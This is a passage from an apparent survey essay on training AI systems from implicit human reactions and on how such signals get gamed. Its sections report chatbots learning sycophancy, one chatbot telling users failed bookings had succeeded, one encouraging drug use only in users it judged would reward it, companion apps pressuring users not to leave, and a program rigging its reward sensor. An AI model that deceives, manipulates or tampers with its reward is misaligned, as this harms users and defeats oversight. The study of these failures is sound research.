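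In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of enjoyment in text rather than faces. They let people chat with more than 40 chatbots and looked for signs such as positive words and longer conversations. They then trained new chatbots on the stored conversations, with a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained chatbots in the same way on about 45,000 exchanges. Eighty people talked to the resulting chatbots and rated them higher than chatbots trained with an earlier method.

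Users could also vote for or against each reply by pressing a button. In the 2019 paper, Jaques and colleagues concluded that relying on manual labels does not scale. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that still only 1 to 3 per cent of users give a chatbot a thumbs up or down. But Jaques and colleagues used the votes to find out which implicit signals went with approval, so a small number of explicit judgements can still be useful for checking what the more plentiful signals mean.

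### The brain's response to a mistake

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic pattern of electrical activity called an error-related potential, which can be recorded from the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG). It occurs without deliberate effort, and it can follow a robot's mistake as well as the person's own. Researchers usually evoke it by having a robot do something that participants do not expect. This makes its meaning slightly uncertain, because an action can be surprising without being bad.

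To detect these potentials, researchers record many short stretches of EEG and label each one according to whether the robot had just made an error. They filter out frequencies that carry little of the signal and train a neural network on the labelled recordings. For a new recording, the network estimates the probability p that the person has just noticed an error. A simple way to use this estimate is to add it to the robot's ordinary reward:

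total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

The weight α determines how much the brain signal affects the reward. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the robot's reward falls by 0.09. If p is 0.5, the network gives even odds that the person noticed an error, and the reward stays the same.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried a similar reward on a simulated robot arm that had to carry a red can to a target without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The EEG network was between 70 and 90 per cent accurate for most of the 12 people whose data the researchers used. They compared the brain signal with a "sparse" reward, based only on successes and collisions, and a "dense" reward, which added continuous guidance about how closely the arm was following an ideal path. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39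 per cent of the time with the brain signal, compared with 0 per cent with the sparse reward and 54 per cent with the dense one.

A second paper, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a similar arm for longer and varied the weight on the brain signal:

| Weight on the brain signal | Successful attempts | Average collisions |
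|---|---|---|
| None (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

Moderate weights on the brain signal helped the arm succeed, but with a weight of 0.5 it did worse than with no brain signal. The researchers suggest that so much noisy criticism made it too cautious. In the first paper, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results. Slightly different reward formulas may partly explain the disagreement, but a designer could not use the two papers to choose a safe weight. Results also varied so much between runs that the differences in collisions may mean little.

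Both papers used the same EEG recordings, so they are not independent evidence about people. The recordings, which Stefan Ehrlich and Gordon Cheng published in 2019, came from 12 participants watching a different robot. Kim's 2025 master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, repeats the first paper's results.

None of the 12 saw the simulated arm. The researchers replayed old recordings during its training, and neither paper explains how they matched a recording to what the arm had just done. If they replayed an "error" recording whenever the arm made what they considered an error, the experiments show that a robot can learn from criticism that is wrong 10 to 30 per cent of the time, but that criticism would have been based on the researchers' own standard. If they did not match the recordings to the arm's movements, the improvement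 must have some other cause. In either case, the experiments cannot show that the arm learned how much space people like a robot to leave around a cereal box, which is the kind of unstated preference that the first paper's approach is meant to capture.

### Blood flow and a robot's performance

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy also measures brain activity, by shining infrared light through the forehead and detecting changes in blood flow. Its signal lags by about 5 to 7 seconds, which makes it slower than EEG, but it tolerates movement better. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) used this method to record 25 people while they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game *Flappy Bird*. When people were only watching, the researchers made the machine start to fail partway through some attempts.

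They then trained programs to estimate from the recordings how well the machine was doing. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 when a program makes no mistakes and falls with false alarms and missed cases.

| Whose recordings the program classified | Good or bad performance | Good, poor or worst |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| One person, after training on that person alone | 0.79 | 0.75 |
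| A group of people, after training on the same group | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| A new person | 0.44–0.54 | 0.26–0.33 |
| A new person, after some training on that person | 0.52–0.57 | 0.35–0.51 |

The programs were no better than chance with most new people. One possible reason is that people's brain signals differ. Another is that the programs learned to recognise particular moments, since each recording consisted of overlapping windows a few seconds long. If overlapping windows ended up in both the training and the test data, the scores for familiar people would be too high. Participants also complained that watching the lander and the bird was dull, and their boredom may also have made the task harder.

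The 2025 study did not train a robot, but a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm to pick up a cube and put it down in the right place. Adding the brain signal to the arm's reward made almost no difference. The arm learned faster when the researchers used the signal to adjust its stored value for each action, and slightly faster when they used it to decide which past experiences the arm should practise on. The larger gains shrank when the researchers deliberately added errors to the brain program's output, so the arm was using the information in it.

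That information may not have reflected the participants' opinions of the robot. The researchers labelled each of the robot's actions by comparing it with what a nearly perfect robot would have done, and trained the brain program to predict those labels. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have judged the actions differently. Someone who had stopped paying attention, for example, would have no opinion of a dropped cube, but the recording would still be labelled "bad".

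### Chatbots and image generators

In a 2026 study, Chang and colleagues extended these methods to generative AI by recording the mouse and eye movements of 59 people as they read answers from chatbots. Predictions of which of two answers a person preferred were only 55 per cent accurate when based on the text alone, and adding the recordings raised this to 64 per cent. Training language models on the improved predictions nearly tripled the gain in the quality of their answers. But these signals mainly reflect attention, and a reader may linger over an answer because it is good or because it is confusing.

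In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues used brain activity to decide whether an image generator should try again. Ten people looked at images and said whether they were satisfied, and the best program predicted their answers from EEG with 81 per cent accuracy. If the program detected dissatisfaction, a language model criticised the image and rewrote the instructions for another attempt. When the system used OpenAI's GPT-4o, users were satisfied with 65 per cent of first images and 92 per cent of final ones.

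This could help people who cannot speak or move, for whom even a reliable yes or no would be valuable. The improvement in the images is weaker evidence that the brain signal helped, because the researchers compared the final images with first attempts. A system that revised its images just as often without EEG might have improved them too. The researchers also left out trials in which people changed their minds about an image when asked again, so the accuracy figure applies only to opinions that stayed the same.

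*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests recording the brain activity of people who rate a language model's answers, and training the model on both the ratings and the recordings. Designers could penalise answers that produce signs of negative emotion, but a true diagnosis might produce such signs as easily as an insult.

Many researchers who want to train chatbots on emotion avoid measuring people. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a language model to play users with invented personalities, problems and hidden intentions. After each reply from the chatbot, the simulated user updated an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the final score, divided by 100, was the chatbot's reward. This training raised a small model's average score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, about the same as GPT-4o's. Its score for casual conversation rose less, from 37.8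 to 62.1, compared with GPT-4o's 80.9.

Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each score through explicit reasoning steps. One can check that the score follows from the invented user's personality and goals, but a real person in that situation might still feel differently. By default, the same language model played the users in training and in the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that simulator scores highly. The researchers do report that the simulator's scores agree well with a psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy.

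Later systems use more detailed versions of this reward. *MICA* (2026) rewards a reply for how far it moves the simulated user towards a target emotional state. If the reward were based on how close the user is to that state, a careless reply to someone already cheerful would score higher than a kind reply to someone in despair. *EIBench* (2026) rewards replies that leave the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, and *EmoLLM* (2026) includes a reward for how much the user's feelings are predicted to improve over a whole conversation. In November, *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) presented a simulator that also estimates what kind of support the user wants at each turn. All of these systems learn from a program's predictions of how people react, so they provide no new evidence about what real reactions reveal.

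### When nobody knows the right answer

In the Robotaxi experiment, the researchers decided what counted as success and used pay to make the observers want it. This was a sensible way to deal with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, which is that nobody can work out what a frown means from frowns alone. Someone who already knows what a person wants can see which events make her frown. The experiment shows that faces carry information about whether a task is going well by a standard the observers share. It does not test what happens when observers want different things, or when nobody knows what they want.

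The researchers could test part of this with a version of the same game in which they secretly pay half the observers for passengers and the other half for roadblocks. If the program could then tell from each person's face which group they were in, it would be detecting individual aims and not just a shared dislike of crashes. But those aims would come from the researchers and would last only as long as the game.

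Longer-term judgements may be harder to read. Cui and colleagues also trained networks to predict how good each of the taxi's moves was for its later earnings, but these networks did no better than always guessing the average. The researchers suspect a technical cause, since a person's face can look almost identical at two moments a fraction of a second apart, even when the correct answers differ. The game was also a poor test because a single move rarely had consequences much later.

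To find out whether people's reactions reveal what they would endorse on reflection, researchers would have to compare those reactions with what the same people say after they have had time to think. None of the robot experiments did this. A passenger in a real taxi may frown when it slows down outside a school, but be glad that evening that it slowed down. A taxi that learned only from her face would have treated slowing down as a mistake.

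## What happens when a system is trained to produce the reaction it measures?

The taxi could also learn to get rid of the passenger's frown without driving any better. If it played her favourite song whenever it slowed down, she might smile outside the school, but the designers would learn very little about the driving from her smile. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it.

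### How charm weakens the evidence

Suppose the strength of a person's reaction to something a system does is the sum of two parts. One is how much the action really benefits her. The other is charm, which here means anything that improves her reaction without doing her any good. Both vary from one action to the next, independently of each other. They follow bell curves and average zero. Benefit has a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average) and charm has a variance of 0.25. The best estimate of the benefit is then:

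expected benefit = reaction × variance of benefit / (variance of benefit + variance of charm)

A reaction of 3 predicts a benefit of 3 × 1/1.25, or 2.4.

The designers then train the system to get stronger reactions. Songs are easier to change than driving, so the system learns to use a lot of charm in some situations and little in others, until the variance of charm reaches 9. The same reaction of 3 now predicts a benefit of 3 × 1/10, or 0.3, even though the passenger may be smiling just as sincerely as before.

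The designers may not notice the change. Suppose the system can choose between 100 actions and picks the one that gets the best reaction:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of charm | 0.25 | 9 |
| Benefit predicted by a reaction of 3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Average reaction to the chosen action | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| Average benefit of the chosen action | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The reaction has nearly tripled, while the benefit has fallen by almost two-thirds.

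This happens because charm varies. If the system added the same amount of charm to everything, designers who knew the amount could subtract it. The result also depends on charm and benefit being independent. They are sometimes positively correlated, as when a funny teacher holds her pupils' attention and so teaches them more. But a system may be most charming when it benefits people least. If charm and benefit had a correlation of −0.5 after training, a reaction of 3 would predict a benefit of about −0.2, so a strong positive reaction would indicate slight harm.

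### Exploiting a reaction or changing the person

The storyteller who adds a dessert to the neighbour's lunch exploits his listener's reaction. She winces more, but she minds unreturned favours no more than before. If he told her stories like this every evening for a year, he might change her values, and she might start keeping count of what her friends owe her. Her winces would then be good evidence of what she values, but his stories would have caused her to value it.

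In this second case, nothing is wrong with the evidence, so the charm calculation does not cover it. The worry is that she has changed in a way she would not have agreed to. Friends and teachers also change people's values, often for the better, so it matters whether she endorses the change on reflection. But she has already changed by the time she reflects, so an observer who wants to know what happened needs some record of what she minded a year ago.

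*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system trained to increase a reward has an incentive to influence whoever supplies the reward, by any means that works. Such a system could influence people's emotions, beliefs and preferences.

### Engagement and anger on social media

Social media companies choose what to show people by predicting how they will respond. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. Around that time, the ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

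The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read them all in random order. For each tweet, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

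| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| How much the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked version. On politics, then, a ranking that held people's attention gave them more of what made them angry and less of what they said they wanted. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the ranked ones, so engagement still had some value as evidence.

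Readers felt happier after seeing the ranked tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, since companies presumably keep the rankings that bring people back.

The researchers also re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore measure their preferences more accurately without improving the view of politics they get.

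The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They felt somewhat worse (by 0.17 standard deviations) about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, but the study did not test whether the feeling lasted. Milli and colleagues mention research by Andrew Guess and others that found Facebook's and Instagram's rankings had no significant effect on people's feelings about their opponents over up to three months. So there is better evidence that these rankings exploit people's reactions than that they change people.

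Facebook's ranking came closer to rewarding emotional reactions themselves than Twitter's, which spread anger without measuring it. Facebook had expanded its "like" button with the emojis "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that from 2017 the ranking counted each emoji as five likes. Posts likely to attract these emojis were also more likely to contain misinformation, spam or clickbait, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

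Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post made it look as if Facebook had singled out anger, when all the new emojis had the same extra weight. The correction is fair, and it suggests that Facebook made a different mistake by treating any strong reaction as a sign that a post was valuable. But a reader who clicks "angry" may well be complaining about the post.

*How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes 2018 research by Facebook that linked large numbers of angry emojis to misinformation about politics and health. Users also said in surveys that they disliked seeing the angry emoji on their posts. Reducing the emoji's weight limited the spread of such content, and the company eventually cut the weight to zero. But an emoji is a poor substitute for a facial expression, because people choose to click on it and can click on "angry" without feeling much.

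### A ChatGPT update that users liked

A chatbot can please people more directly, by flattering them or agreeing with them even when they are wrong. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

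OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but they did not include one for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

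The testers' unease was an emotional reaction, or something close to one, and it turned out to be better evidence than the ratings. The testers had spent a lot of time with earlier models, so their feelings drew on relevant experience. The model had also been rewarded for getting a thumbs-up, but nobody had trained it to make the testers feel comfortable.

OpenAI described this as an early assessment and gave no measurements. It had made several changes at once, including to how ChatGPT remembered users, so it is hard to tell how much the ratings contributed.

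Sycophancy can also come from training that doesn't use ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined three families of open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers have released copies from each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy appeared while the models were learning to predict text and then to imitate example answers, before the developers trained them on people's preferences.

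*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed. One analysis found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, which suggests that training on preferences rewards sycophancy. Another study found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later check of OpenAI's models at the same stage did not find it. We therefore can't assume that training on preferences made a chatbot sycophantic, although it could still make an existing tendency worse.

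### Learning which users to manipulate

To isolate the effect of ratings, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot, the small language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings alone. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those rated thumbs-up, and repeated the process several times.

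In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting the idea. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking system failed, and users gave the chatbot bad ratings if it admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and telling users that their bookings had succeeded.

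Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore ran a version in which only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, while the rest preferred good advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2 per cent from hints in their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem.

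A small minority of users can make a thumbs-up useless as evidence that a reply was helpful. Suppose 98 users in 100 give a thumbs-up to 80 per cent of helpful replies and 20 per cent of harmful ones, and the other two do the reverse. If the chatbot gives everyone the same mixture of replies, a thumbs-up is about 3.7 times as likely after a helpful reply as after a harmful one. If it learns to send only harmful replies to those two users and only helpful replies to everyone else, both kinds get a thumbs-up 80 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a thumbs-up no longer indicates whether a reply was helpful, although nobody's tastes have changed.

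A third set of conversations comes closer to changing the person. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them would go ahead. Their later ratings accurately reflected their improved, though simulated, mood.

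Williams and colleagues accept that this last set-up is unrealistic, and they did not test real users. They also chose situations where they expected manipulation to be rewarded. The experiments show that a model trained on ratings can learn to find people who reward bad behaviour, if there are any, but not how many such people there are.

### How people rate flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how real people respond to flattery. They first gave 11 language models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. When given online forum posts whose writers other members had agreed were in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

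In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half talked to a chatbot that approved of what they had done, and half to one that disapproved. Those whose chatbot approved felt 25 per cent more strongly that they had been right, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated the quality of the chatbot's replies 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again.

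In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply, and the effects on their judgement were larger. Telling people that a reply came from a person rather than an AI system raised their opinion of it, but made no significant difference to how much flattery swayed them.

These ratings fit the charm calculation well, but there was no neutral chatbot to compare with, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of the disapproving one. Nobody independent judged who had been right in the conflicts people remembered, so some of those who left the conversation feeling more confident may have had good reason to. Straight after the conversation, the researchers measured what people intended to do, but they did not follow up to see whether people apologised.

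Friendly advice can be mistaken for flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) used a language model to rewrite people's comments so that they sounded more receptive to the other person's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on measures of social sycophancy, even when they still told the person being advised that he was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues counted explicit endorsements, which should be less open to this problem. Appropriate agreement can also be mistaken for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test called SycoDrift, which labels how valid each user's claim is in order to distinguish appropriate agreement from agreement with someone who needs correcting.

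Whether something counts as charm therefore depends on its effect. If a gentle tone helps someone accept that he was wrong, the tone is part of the benefit.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models become more sycophantic when a user's message includes emotional context. A chatbot may therefore be least likely to present the other side of an argument to people who are too angry to see it themselves.

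### Approval and regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked at how users rate conversations that may harm them. The researchers used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. In some conversations, for example, Claude wrote dozens of romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

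The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words in ways that did not reflect their values. Many of these users expressed regret in comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I regretted it instantly".

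Ratings were again above average where users had apparently come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory. Most of them showed no regret, presumably because they thought Claude had helped them see the truth. A camera would probably have recorded interest or relief on their faces. Neither ratings nor emotional reactions are much use for detecting a harm until the person notices it.

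People choose whether to rate a conversation, so these ratings may not be typical. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The classifiers also make mistakes. The researchers could not see what happened after a conversation ended, so they would have missed any later regret.

Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores as the chatbot's reward instead of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, such as requests for Claude to make a personal decision for the user. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the preference model to pick the best from groups of different sizes. Choosing from a larger group selects more strongly for a high score,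 as choosing from 100 actions did in the earlier example. Larger groups did not substantially change the share of chosen replies that were disempowering. A carefully trained reward can therefore avoid the worst effects of raw approval, but this one did not correct the problem.

### Companion chatbots

A rating given straight after a conversation cannot show how months of conversations affect someone. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers measured outcomes including loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effects of talking to ChatGPT by voice depended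 on how people felt at the start and how long they used it. The role of time is hard to interpret, because people who are already unhappy may choose to talk for longer.

Phang and colleagues also analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. If a company rewarded ChatGPT for the emotions it detected, the model would learn mostly from this small group, whose needs may differ from other users'.

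In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured wanting and liking separately, a distinction Berridge drew in his work on rats. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to create five versions. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in becoming the user's friend. The coldest was formal and avoided any relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

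After the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. A company that relied on ratings from a single conversation would have greatly overestimated how much people would keep liking a warm chatbot. People did not find the warm versions more helpful, either at the start or later.

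Yet people's attachment grew. Each week the researchers asked how sad participants felt when their conversations ended, and used the answers as a measure of wanting. Sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose over the month. At the same time, people felt less and less understood. The researchers sorted participants by how their own answers changed:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
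|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Did not rise | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person ended up in the last group, which is the worrying one.

Sadness at parting is a loose measure of wanting, because people can be sad to leave someone without craving their company. Much of the increase also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. Because the researchers had asked them to talk to it every weekday, the study could not show who would have kept coming back unprompted.

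The study also has some of the best evidence that a chatbot can change what people want. After a month of talking to a warm version, participants were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the warm versions made no significant difference a month later. An accurate measure of what the month-long group wanted at the end could still have reflected the chatbot they happened to get.

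It isn't clear that this change was bad for them. The warm versions improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health over the month. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

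Longer use may have different effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. But this is weaker evidence of a cause than a randomised trial would provide, since people whose friendships are already fading may turn to a companion app.

Some apps also seem to try to influence people's feelings when they leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a language model chat with companions on six apps and then say goodbye. The 1,200 replies they collected included several manipulative tactics. Some companions implied that leaving would hurt them, some pressed the user with questions, and others carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The replies do not show whether the companies trained the companions to do this or the companions picked it up from human conversation.

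### Would faces be harder to exploit?

Few of these studies involved anything like a wince. Most of the signals were clicks or deliberate ratings:

| Case | Signal | What the signal was used for |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, in Milli and colleagues | Replies, retweets, viewing time | Ranking tweets |
| Facebook, in Merrill and Oremus | Emojis chosen by users | Ranking posts |
| GPT-4o, described by OpenAI | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Training, with other rewards |
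| Williams and colleagues | Simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Training |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ratings of quality and trust | Comparing two kinds of advice |
| Sharma and colleagues | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Comparing conversations |
| Kirk and colleagues | Reports of liking and sadness | Comparing versions of a chatbot |

The charm calculation applies to any signal with more than one cause, and a smile has at least as many causes as a thumbs-up. A face may be easier to exploit. Someone who suspects a chatbot of flattering her can refuse to give it a good rating, but she may already have smiled. A camera would also record her continuously, giving the system many more chances to learn what makes her smile. These are reasons to expect trouble, but none of these studies tested whether training corrupts facial expressions faster than it corrupts ratings.

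Someone who favours emotional signals can fairly reply that in most of the cases that went wrong, people were clicking buttons, and having a moment to think did not stop them from rewarding flattery. Distress can also expose a problem that ratings miss. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the helpfulness ratings did not show that people who talked to the warm versions were becoming sadder to leave. If a person looks miserable while giving a companion app a polite thumbs-up, the look may be better evidence than the rating.

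But this works only if the system is not trained to remove the distress. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that admitted a failed booking would presumably have upset its users, while one that lied about it would have left them calm. A system rewarded for calm faces would have learned to lie in the same way, and a real customer would have had no reason to look worried until she got to the airport.

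## How can reactions inform a system without becoming its goal?

If the booking chatbot's goal were to get the customer onto her flight, it would gain nothing by lying to keep her calm. It could still learn from her face, since a worried look might mean that it had booked the wrong day. Several groups of researchers have tried to build this idea into the mathematics of learning systems. They give a system the goal of serving a person's values without specifying those values, and have it treat the person's signals as evidence of them.

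### A chess program that rigs its own score

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that changing the goal in this way is not enough by itself. Wireheading means interfering with whatever measures a system's reward. For example, a clever enough chess program that gets a reward of 1 for each win could alter its sensor to always report 1. In value reinforcement learning, the program has a set of possible utility functions, each of which gives a value to every outcome, and a probability that each function is correct. When a reward arrives, the program rules out every function that would have given a different reward for what happened.

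Suppose the program can either reach a neutral position or lose, and it is considering two utility functions:

| Possible utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The program can rig its sensor to report 1 and then lose on purpose. Only the second function gives losing a value of 1, so the program will become certain that losing is good and count the loss as worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0, so the program prefers to cheat. It treats the reward as evidence, but chooses an action that produces misleading evidence for an easier goal.

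Everitt and Hutter forbid the program from taking an action if the rewards it expects to see don't match the rewards implied by its current beliefs about the goal. If it rigs the sensor and loses, it expects to see a reward of 1 with certainty, but it believes there is only a 1/3 probability that losing deserves a reward of 1, so it may not do this. With an unrigged sensor, losing has an expected reward of (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1), or −1/3, and the program chooses the neutral position.

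The program can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can no longer plan to convince itself of something. Similarly, deciding to look in the fridge should not change your estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. In a simulation with 20 possible states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always rigged its reward. Under most settings, the program following the rule could choose only states where the reward was not rigged.

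The proof covers a single decision and assumes that the program's two sets of expectations agree whenever the sensor is accurate. It also assumes that the program's actions don't change the person's utility function, so it does not apply to a system that changes what people value. The rule could also fail to stop flattery. If a chatbot has already concluded from its ratings that people value flattery, the high ratings it expects for flattering them will match the ratings its beliefs imply, so it will find no mismatch.

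*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines wireheading, in which a system interferes with the measurement of its reward. More often, the measurement works as intended but captures the designer's aim badly, as when people give a thumbs-up because they like being flattered. Preventing a system from controlling its reward signal solves the first problem, but the second requires a better account of what the signal means.

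### Reading a written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) explain how a reward written by a designer can inform a robot without becoming its goal. They assume the designer probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. The robot should therefore take seriously every goal that would have led to the same behaviour in those situations, because she could have meant any of them.

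Researchers tested inverse reward design in a small simulated world. The designer had written a reward for a robot crossing dirt and grass, and the researchers then put the robot on a map that also contained lava. The reward did not cover lava, and a robot that followed it literally was much more likely to drive into some. A robot using inverse reward design treated the designer's view of lava as unknown, because the training map had contained none. It planned for the worst case and usually went round the lava.

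The same reasoning applies to a taxi whose designer wrote its reward as "make the passenger smile". During testing, passengers smiled when the taxi drove well, so she may have meant either smiles or good driving. Later the taxi discovers that songs also produce smiles. Suppose careful driving scores 7 by either standard, while careless driving with a song scores 10 for smiles and 2 for driving. A taxi that takes its reward literally will play the song and drive carelessly. One that plans for the worst case will compare the lowest score for each option, 7 and 2, and drive carefully. The extra smiles don't raise the song's worst-case score, because the designer may have wanted only good driving. The taxi also can't influence this evidence of what she wanted, since she wrote the reward before it set off.

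Planning for the worst case can make a robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava, and they suggest having it ask the designer questions instead. The method also depends on including the right goal among the possibilities. If good driving is not on the taxi's list of possible goals, planning for the worst case will not add it.

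### Treating a signal as a choice

People also give signals while a system is running. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use one formula for many of these, including corrections, instructions and switching a robot off. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, and link every option to something the robot might do:

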